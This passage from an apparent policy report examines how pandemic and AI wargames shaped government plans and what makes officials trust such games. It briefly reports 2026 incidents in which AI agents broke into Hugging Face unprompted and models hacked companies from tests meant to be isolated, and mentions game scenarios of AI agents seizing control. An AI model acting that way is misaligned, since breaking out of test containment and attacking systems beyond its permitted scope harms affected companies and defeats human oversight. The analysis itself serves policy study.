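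| March 2017 | The government sets up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to act on the lessons |
| August 2017 | A senior official warns that the work still lacks resources |
| April 2018 | Two ministers report good progress but put off their next update until early 2019, a year after the work was due to finish |
| November 2018 to November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| 23 January 2020 | The board meets again, on the day that China locks down Wuhan |
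| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons remain incomplete |

The last figure comes from *Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation* (2020), a progress table published by the inquiry. Officials drew it up several months into the pandemic, so they had presumably completed no more than eight lessons when COVID-19 arrived.

Cygnus had some effect. As part of the board's work, officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and they later used it as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. They had also done some work on managing a large number of deaths, but they hadn't finished planning how hospitals and care homes would handle a surge of patients. Counting completed lessons gives them all equal weight, although a draft law costs far less than extra capacity in care homes.

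Scotland had yet to complete 8 of the 22 lessons when the pandemic began. The two governments may not have counted in the same way, and Scotland's own board also stopped meeting for months. Still, if Scotland did complete more, the lessons themselves can't have been the only obstacle to completing them.

### How the lessons got lost

Nobody in the government seems to have rejected Cygnus's conclusions, but the government failed to follow through on them, starting at the February 2017 meeting. The ministers agreed to look into keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for different kinds of pandemic, and more radical ways of slowing transmission. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the exercise's central conclusion, and the board then left all three matters out of its work plan. The ministers had not made sure that anyone was responsible for acting on their requests.

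The board's existence also reassured people. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had understood that essentially everything was in hand because a structure existed with the resources to do the work. Within months of his arrival, the board had stopped meeting. Hallett found that officials tended to create processes for solving problems and to use jargon that hid unfinished tasks. A minister would have learned more by asking how many beds care homes could provide than by asking whether there was a board.

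In 2018 and 2019, the government also moved staff from pandemic planning to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers argued that this work also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, improved its understanding of supply chains and built up stocks of medicines. But Yellowhammer can't fully explain the delay. The warning about resources came in August 2017, and the readiness board had missed its original deadline by early 2018. The head of the government's emergency planning staff said no-deal planning grew significantly later, in the months before November 2018. Hallett concludes that the work would have been late anyway. The Cabinet Office had also set aside other work to deal with at least 32 emergencies since 2009, so a plan that needed a few years without emergencies was unlikely to succeed.

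Staff turnover made it harder to remember what earlier exercises had found. A 2003 SARS exercise called Shipshape had already pointed to problems with contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. Similar problems came up repeatedly over the next thirteen years. An official who arrived in 2016 could easily have thought Cygnus's findings were new.

Outsiders who might have kept pressing the government to act often couldn't see the results. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another body went to court in 2020. It didn't learn until 2022 about Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on the coronavirus that causes MERS. Its chief executive told the inquiry that councils would have changed their planning if they had known about issues such as quarantine.

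### The wrong disease

Carrying out all 22 lessons would still have left a large gap in preparedness, because Cygnus was about influenza. Its players also started in week seven of the outbreak, too late to practise stopping the disease early. Hallett found that no exercise in any part of the UK before 2020 had tried out mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

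Exercise Alice was closer to the right threat, but it was small. The health department began work on how East Asian countries used quarantine but paused it to save staff time. Nobody asked what would happen if a new coronavirus spread as widely as the influenza in Cygnus.

South Korea and Taiwan were better prepared, and both had learned from real outbreaks. After MERS in 2015, South Korea built up isolation beds and a network of laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. Britain had only one confirmed case of SARS. Perhaps a real epidemic motivates a government in a way that an exercise can't. The American reaction to Dark Winter before and after September 11 also suggests this. But Hallett thinks the swine flu pandemic of 2009, which turned out to be mild, gave British governments a false sense of security.

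Hallett recommends a pandemic exercise across the UK at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge the plans for it. After any civil emergency exercise, governments should publish a report within three months and an action plan setting out who will do what within six months. These rules would make lessons harder to lose, though a government could still publish a plan and not fund it. In its June 2025 update, the UK Government (2025) marked a related recommendation, on regular reports to Parliament, as closed, but did not mark its entries on holding exercises and publishing their lessons as closed.

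### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran a similar exercise just before COVID-19. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China. Officials declare a pandemic 47 days after the first outbreak, when they expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

More than a dozen federal agencies took part in the 2019 Crimson Contagion exercise, along with several states and hospitals. A New York Times investigation, which also appears as Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, describes a draft report from October 2019, marked "not to be disclosed". Federal agencies had competed over who was in charge, and states couldn't work out what equipment was available. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) gives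 more space to coordination than to any other subject, and also covers funding, legal powers and resources. HuffPost, citing the Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

This is weaker evidence of neglect than Cygnus, because the government had months to act instead of years. Under Hallett's timetable, an exercise that ended in August 2019 would have needed a report by November and an action plan by February 2020, when the virus was already spreading. The government could not have rebuilt its stockpiles in that time, though it could have decided who was in charge.

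The exercise wasn't the first warning either. The majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that officials and experts had warned about gaps in planning for decades. Dark Winter, held eighteen years earlier, had also shown confusion between levels of government. Another exercise would probably have produced many of the same findings, and more evidence of the problem would have been less useful than an official with the power to fix it.

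### An AI plan that came partly from a game

At least one government agency says that two exercises helped to shape an official plan about AI. After organising the simulated attack on an AI system in June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a second exercise that September. In January 2025, it published the plan, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies and agencies can share information about attacks on AI systems.

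A document names the games in this case, and the order of events is consistent with their having influenced the playbook. But CISA had planned to write a playbook before the games, so they could have influenced its contents but not the decision to produce it. The companies might also have given much the same advice in ordinary meetings. The playbook is voluntary and mostly concerns cyberattacks on AI systems, so it is weak evidence that a game can persuade a government to prepare for an AI that escapes human control.

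The playbook had advantages that Cygnus's lessons lacked. One agency was responsible for it and had set itself a deadline, its staff needed answers that the players could supply in a day, and it cost very little. The shutdown plans and the back channel to Beijing that RAND's players wanted would need money and the cooperation of several departments, and the back channel would also need China's agreement. An exercise might help with such a plan if the organisers persuaded the responsible department to promise a response before play began.

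Any future AI law will be hard to trace to a game. If Congress acts on AI and cyberattacks, supporters of the 2026 House war game may claim some of the credit, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the game. A researcher would have to separate the effect of the game from that of the incident, as with Dark Winter and the attacks of 2001.

To make a game's effects easier to trace, organisers could record before play which measures the participants' offices already have in draft and how much money they have set aside. A year later, they could ask the same offices what had changed and for documents explaining why. If a measure first appeared in a budget after the game, and an internal note written before any real incident cited the game as the reason, the evidence that the game influenced policy would be much more convincing than anything we have for Dark Winter.

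## What makes players trust a game or dismiss it?

An official will cite a game in an internal note only if she trusts it, but her reasons for trusting or dismissing it may have little to do with its validity. For example, she may turn down an invitation to play because it contains the word "game".

CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019) lists ten elements of a wargame that can go wrong, including the scenario, the rules, the participants, the audience and the surrounding culture. People who run games have plenty of advice on these matters, but most of it rests on their own experience. The organisers of the AI games described so far did not test whether changing one feature, such as the debrief, made players trust the game more. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from experiments on other subjects.

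### The people in the room

Cash and colleagues found that people who can't check a technical claim tend to judge it by who is behind it. In an experiment published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students the same articles but attributed them to different sources. For example, they attributed an article on atomic submarines either to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. More students adopted an article's view when they thought its source was trustworthy, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. A famous player might similarly make a game's lesson more persuasive, but the effect might fade before policymakers write a budget.

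Facilitators' knowledge matters as well as fame. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the qualifications of the three Intelligence Rising facilitators because the scenarios depend on what the facilitators know. One studied the history and philosophy of science, one computer science and one information systems, and all three have worked on the future of AI. None lists a government post or diplomatic training, although the game covers relations between great powers, so a diplomat could reasonably trust their account of AI research more than their ruling on a treaty.

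Some military games also lack people with the right expertise. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed Pentagon wargaming in *Defense Analysis* (2023). An official told GAO that one research centre knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to judge players' moves properly. Officials from several organisations also reported trouble finding people qualified to play the enemy. These accounts come from people who run or pay for games, and GAO didn't measure how players reacted.

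High-ranking players can make a game look important but stop others from speaking. The US Naval War College had this problem between the world wars, when its games mixed junior lieutenants with admirals. According to Leong's essay in *The Forge*, everyone wore civilian clothes and nobody used ranks. Leong believes, from this history, that such measures help players learn. A minister's staff will recognise her even in different clothes, so the organiser of an AI game might do better to put them on another team.

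### Roles, assumptions and rulings

A player who finds one mistake in the part of a game she knows from her own work may doubt the rest. Pentagon officials told GAO that outside organisations often lack access to classified information, which makes their games less realistic and can lead players to flawed conclusions. Designers of AI games face a similar obstacle, because AI companies have become more secretive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who relies on public information probably has a limited or flawed picture. An engineer from one of these companies might notice that a game's assumptions are out of date but be forbidden to explain why.

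More detail doesn't always make a game more credible. An article in Military Strategy Magazine argues that wargames shouldn't try to reproduce combat and logistics rigorously, because their purpose is to make people take decisions. This is also an opinion, but a sensible one. Northgate's players need a board if a real board could stop a release, but they don't need an accurate payroll.

Players may also lose trust when a ruling seems arbitrary. Some wargames have a separate team of adjudicators, and according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, one purpose of this is to prevent scepticism about the facilitator, "either voiced or unspoken". Unspoken scepticism is harder to deal with, since an official may leave without raising it. Designers from CNA, writing in War on the Rocks, advise their colleagues to be honest about how rigorous a game is and what it leaves out. Pentagon officials told GAO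 that they prefer software whose workings they can inspect.

An experiment reported in 1990 by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley suggests that people value being heard. The experimenter set students a work target. Students who could give their opinion before it was set thought the procedure fairest, but those who could speak only after it was final still thought the procedure fairer than did those who couldn't speak at all.

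Letting players object to rulings may make them trust the organiser more even if she never changes one, which should worry an honest organiser a little. She could show that the objections mattered by publishing them in the after-action report, with the number of rulings she reversed.

### Debriefs, closed doors and the word "game"

Parson and Bartels both want players to examine a game critically after it ends. In a 2013 study of other kinds of training, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average. They did not measure how much participants trusted the exercises.

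A good debrief may even reduce players' trust in a game. Northgate's players should have less confidence in the theft once they learn that the facilitator made up the one-in-three chance of it happening. An organiser who asks only whether players found the game convincing would count that loss of confidence as a failure.

Confidentiality can help players trust one another. A 2008 study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that US Federal Reserve policymakers became less willing to voice disagreement after the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to trust the result. The reporters who had to leave the House war game had received a summary of the scenario, according to coverage quoted by the House Committee on Homeland Security. They could therefore describe the crisis but not how the members responded.

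Organisers of AI-risk games could publish the scenario, the rules and every ruling without revealing who said what. Most Pentagon wargames are classified, but the Marine Corps told the Government Accountability Office it planned to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days of each game.

The word "game" might put serious people off, or it might free them to try something they would never propose in a meeting. A name can change how people play. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play the prisoner's dilemma. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round when the researchers called it the Community Game, but about a third did when they called it the Wall Street Game.

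That experiment doesn't show whether officials trust a "tabletop exercise" more than a "game". Organisers seem to think the name matters. OpenAI uses the term "preparedness exercises", and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising a "scenario exploration exercise". They also speculate that some business publications avoid the language of wargaming. An organiser could test whether the name affects attendance by inviting half of a ministry's staff to a "game" and the other half to an "exercise", then comparing how many accept.

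### Bosses, players and sponsors

Even with the right people and clear rules, a game can lose credibility if someone with power interferes. *The Three Witches of War Gaming* (Downes-Martin, 2014) compares the game director's bosses, the senior players and the sponsor to the witches who lead Macbeth to ruin. Downes-Martin, who taught at the Naval War College and had more than thirty years' experience of wargaming, argues that senior people usually aren't experts in game design, or no longer are, and that they have a conflict of interest because they care about the result.

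Downes-Martin gives an example of each kind of trouble. One director's boss and an officer from the sponsor's staff together changed a major game halfway through, over the director's objections, so the analysts could no longer compare play before and after the change. In another game, a retired three-star officer redesigned the rules during play and seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had asked for the game. In a third case, a sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the game's main objective was, but when he insisted on seeing the sponsor, the sponsor flatly contradicted them.

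His remedy is to interview the sponsor in person for about an hour, asking four main questions: what do you want, why do you want it, why don't you have it already, and when do you leave your post? The last one matters because a sponsor who moves on before the report is finished can't use it. If someone still forces a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage and record the change and its source in the report. In War on the Rocks, Bartels similarly advises sponsors to explain what the game has to achieve and leave designers room to decide how.

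Downes-Martin describes his own experience and doesn't estimate how often such interference happens. But officials gave GAO similar accounts. Staff at one military command wondered whether an aerospace contractor had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. Officials also warned that game designers inside the Pentagon might avoid results that would embarrass their superiors.

In AI games, the same people often choose the question, design the game, run it and write the report. RAND started its Day After games on its own initiative, and Intelligence Rising's facilitators helped create the game they study. This arrangement protects the team from pressure by an outside sponsor, but it also means that nobody has to ask the team why it wants the game.

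Downes-Martin cites three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers thought they already knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected to reproduce their experiments exactly. The first and third are easy to meet in an AI game, though he isn't accusing game designers of fraud and nothing suggests that the AI teams have committed any. An outsider could put Downes-Martin's questions to the designers and print their answers at the front of the report.

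### Who pays for the AI games

RAND's report on losing control of AI names seven sources of gifts: DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Founders Pledge, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, Good Ventures, Longview and Coefficient Giving. Several of them, including Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), have long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND also used income from its own operations.

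The Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, first funded the study of Intelligence Rising, and a donation from Ramana Kumar funded its continuation. Five of the study's 43 games took place at effective altruism conferences. Clients paid the facilitators' fees at roughly half of the games, though the facilitators often waived them. Since 2024 the game has belonged to a British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, whose purposes include raising awareness of AI risk.

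A sceptical official could suspect that people who already fear AI are paying for games that make others fear it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues openly state that one of Intelligence Rising's two purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher says he would like members of the Trump administration to play, and hopes the game would help them realise that developers have to coordinate. An official who read this before playing would know what he hoped she would learn.

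None of the players or officials quoted so far gives funding as a reason for dismissing a game, but funding does affect how experts in another field judge evidence. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues reported an experiment in which 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. Drug-company funding made the doctors less confident in a trial and less willing to prescribe the drug, whether the trial was rigorous or weak. Officials may be more forgiving of games funded by philanthropists, who don't profit from fear of AI as a company profits from a drug.

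The organisers' first reply is that they disclose all this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set out their funding, fees and overlapping roles, so readers can take them into account. RAND's disclosures vary. The funding statement in its paper on Tsunami credits philanthropic supporters without naming them, and its *Infinite Potential* report on the economy credits RAND's own resources, including unrestricted gifts. The economic report and the one on losing control both draw on the Business and Civil Society scenario, but only the second report's funding statement names donors.

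RAND also says that donors have no influence on its findings and that its research reports go through rigorous peer review. Both safeguards are useful, but they apply mainly to RAND's conclusions. Donors can still affect which subjects get studied, because a research centre on AGI can run more games about AGI with more funding. Reviewers can catch a conclusion that the notes don't support, but they can't rerun the game to see whether another group would have behaved differently.

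Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run games about AI so that they can all compare lessons. This is the best of the replies, provided the teams really differ from one another. RAND and CSIS already run their own games, and a designer who expects AI to progress slowly could add another. If her players asked for the same emergency plans as RAND's players, it would be much harder to dismiss the request as the product of one network.

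### Two hours or five

Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, and "it just doesn't work". RAND's Day After games last two hours. Both lengths could be right, because players do different things in the two games.

If a briefing and a debrief take 20 minutes each and every turn takes half an hour, a two-hour session has room for two turns and a five-hour session has room for eight. In two turns, Northgate can sign a testing agreement and break it, but the game ends before the president can find out and respond. A game about how races develop needs later turns, in which players face the consequences of their earlier decisions.

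RAND's crisis games don't need adjudicators. In all four games of Robot Insurgency, players were told in the second briefing that AI agents were to blame, whatever they had decided in the first turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a similar format, the decision game, which takes one or two hours and often needs no adjudication because the players' choices don't alter the story. Fixing the story in advance saves the organiser time, but it removes the feeling of responsibility that Perla and McGrady consider so important.

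A short game may attract people who would never give up a whole afternoon. RAND's players included former deputy secretaries. An organiser with ten hours could also run five short games for five groups, or two long ones. But nobody seems to have compared the two lengths directly, so "it just doesn't work" remains a designer's judgement. An organiser could compare the lengths by stopping half of her groups after two hours, letting the others play on, and asking everyone a month later what they remembered and had done about it.

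The time people give a game is also a sign of their commitment to it. Downes-Martin thinks a sponsor's willingness to sit through a detailed interview shows how much the game matters to the sponsor's organisation. If a minister can spare only two hours, the organiser could ask for a third hour some weeks later to go through the findings. Attention also depends on the setting. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people who played online tended to lose interest or answer emails.

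### What the auditors found

The Pentagon has far more experience with wargames than any AI organisation, yet its games have credibility problems. *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), an opinion piece from the Washington think tank CNAS, complained that many wargames produced reports based on bad data and shaped by institutional and personal bias. Another commentary, published in War on the Rocks about five years after Pentagon leaders began promoting wargames, concluded that nobody yet knew whether the games were working.

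GAO's 2023 review of games meant for analysis, not teaching, found that officials across the Pentagon used ten different sets of guidance on quality. It identified 13 principles that the sets shared, covering how to design, run, document and analyse a game. Officials generally agreed with the list, but also stressed that nobody should use a single wargame to justify a major decision. In *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds* (Gordon, 2023), Becca Wasser, who ran the CNAS gaming lab, similarly recommends always pairing a game's results with other research.

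The biggest barrier to using the results was that people couldn't find them. The Pentagon had set up a central store of wargame information in 2015, but most organisations didn't have to contribute to it. Some officials had never heard of it, and others thought it had closed. Information about games was spread across several systems, and some results were never recorded. No military service had standard training or qualifications for the people who run games. Eight of the eleven major commands said they lacked the resources for the games they needed.

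The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO lists three as complete, all about training. The Navy now has qualification requirements for people who direct, develop and analyse wargames, and runs a two-week introductory course. The Air Force and the Space Force have also set educational standards. The other seven recommendations remain open, including those on sharing data and on a common calendar of games, and GAO had received no update on them as of December 2025.

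Better training may improve future games, but officials also need to be able to find reports on past ones. Sharing reports is easier for AI games because they usually aren't classified. Their organisers could agree on a public register that lists every session, including those that went badly or taught nobody anything. Readers could then see whether a published finding came from every game or only from the most dramatic ones.

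### Did the incidents of summer 2026 make the games more believable?

In July 2026, real AI agents did some of what the games had depicted. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, and on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that should have been cut off from the internet.

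A limited search found no player or official saying that the incidents had changed how they saw a game, though officials may now find such scenarios easier to believe. The closest statement it found is the Effective Altruism Forum post whose writer felt AI risk "in my bones" after the swarm, but that post is about the risk rather than a game.

The order of events doesn't show that the games influenced policy. On the day of the House war game, OpenAI made its announcement and Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced AI models. Two days later, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. RAND's players had asked for a shutdown plan a year earlier, but the dates don't show that the Act's sponsors had heard of RAND's game.

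Some members were also worried well before July. At a congressional roundtable in April, Eli Crane, who later played the House war game, asked whether the AI race meant that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Many members there were troubled by Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do. If Crane had asked his question in August, it could easily have been misattributed to the war game or the Hugging Face attack.

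The incidents also support some scenarios more than others. SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* lists the AI attacks in the House game, including stolen passwords, misinformation and malicious instructions slipped to an AI system. China was behind the simulated campaign, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. That attack is closer to Robot Insurgency, but doesn't make it more likely that agents could take over factories.

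Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players' early worries about privacy and disinformation were especially common before the release of ChatGPT. They also noticed that players in later years arrived knowing more about AI risk, which left more time for the harder problems of racing and cooperation. These are the facilitators' impressions, but they suggest that real events can change where a game's discussion starts.

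RAND could test this fairly cheaply by running Robot Insurgency again with similar players. Analysts could record every objection to the premise and compare these with any objections in the old notes. They should also ask the new players whether the incidents affected their view, because people have learned a great deal about AI in other ways since 2025.

The table sets out how strong the evidence is for each factor.

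| Factor | Best evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Standing of facilitators and players | Hovland and Weiss's experiment; officials' reports to GAO | Good that a source's reputation matters at first; weak for games |
| Realistic roles and assumptions | Officials' reports to GAO; facilitators' impressions | Weak |
| Open rules and a chance to object | Lind and colleagues' experiment; designers' advice | Good for seeming fair; weak for trust in a game's lesson |
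| Debrief | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's review | Good for performance; indirect for trust |
| Confidentiality | Study of Federal Reserve meetings | Moderate for candour; may reduce outsiders' trust |
| The word "game" | Liberman and colleagues' experiment | Good that names change play; indirect for trust |
| Freedom from interference | Downes-Martin's experience; officials' reports to GAO | Consistent testimony, but no measurements |
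| Funding | Kesselheim and colleagues' experiment with doctors | Good for drug trials; untested for AI games |
| Playing time | Designers' opinions; RAND's success in recruiting senior players | Weak |
| Access to past results | GAO's review | Good that barriers exist; indirect for trust |
| Real incidents | Facilitators' impressions of the period around ChatGPT | Very weak; no direct statement found about summer 2026 |
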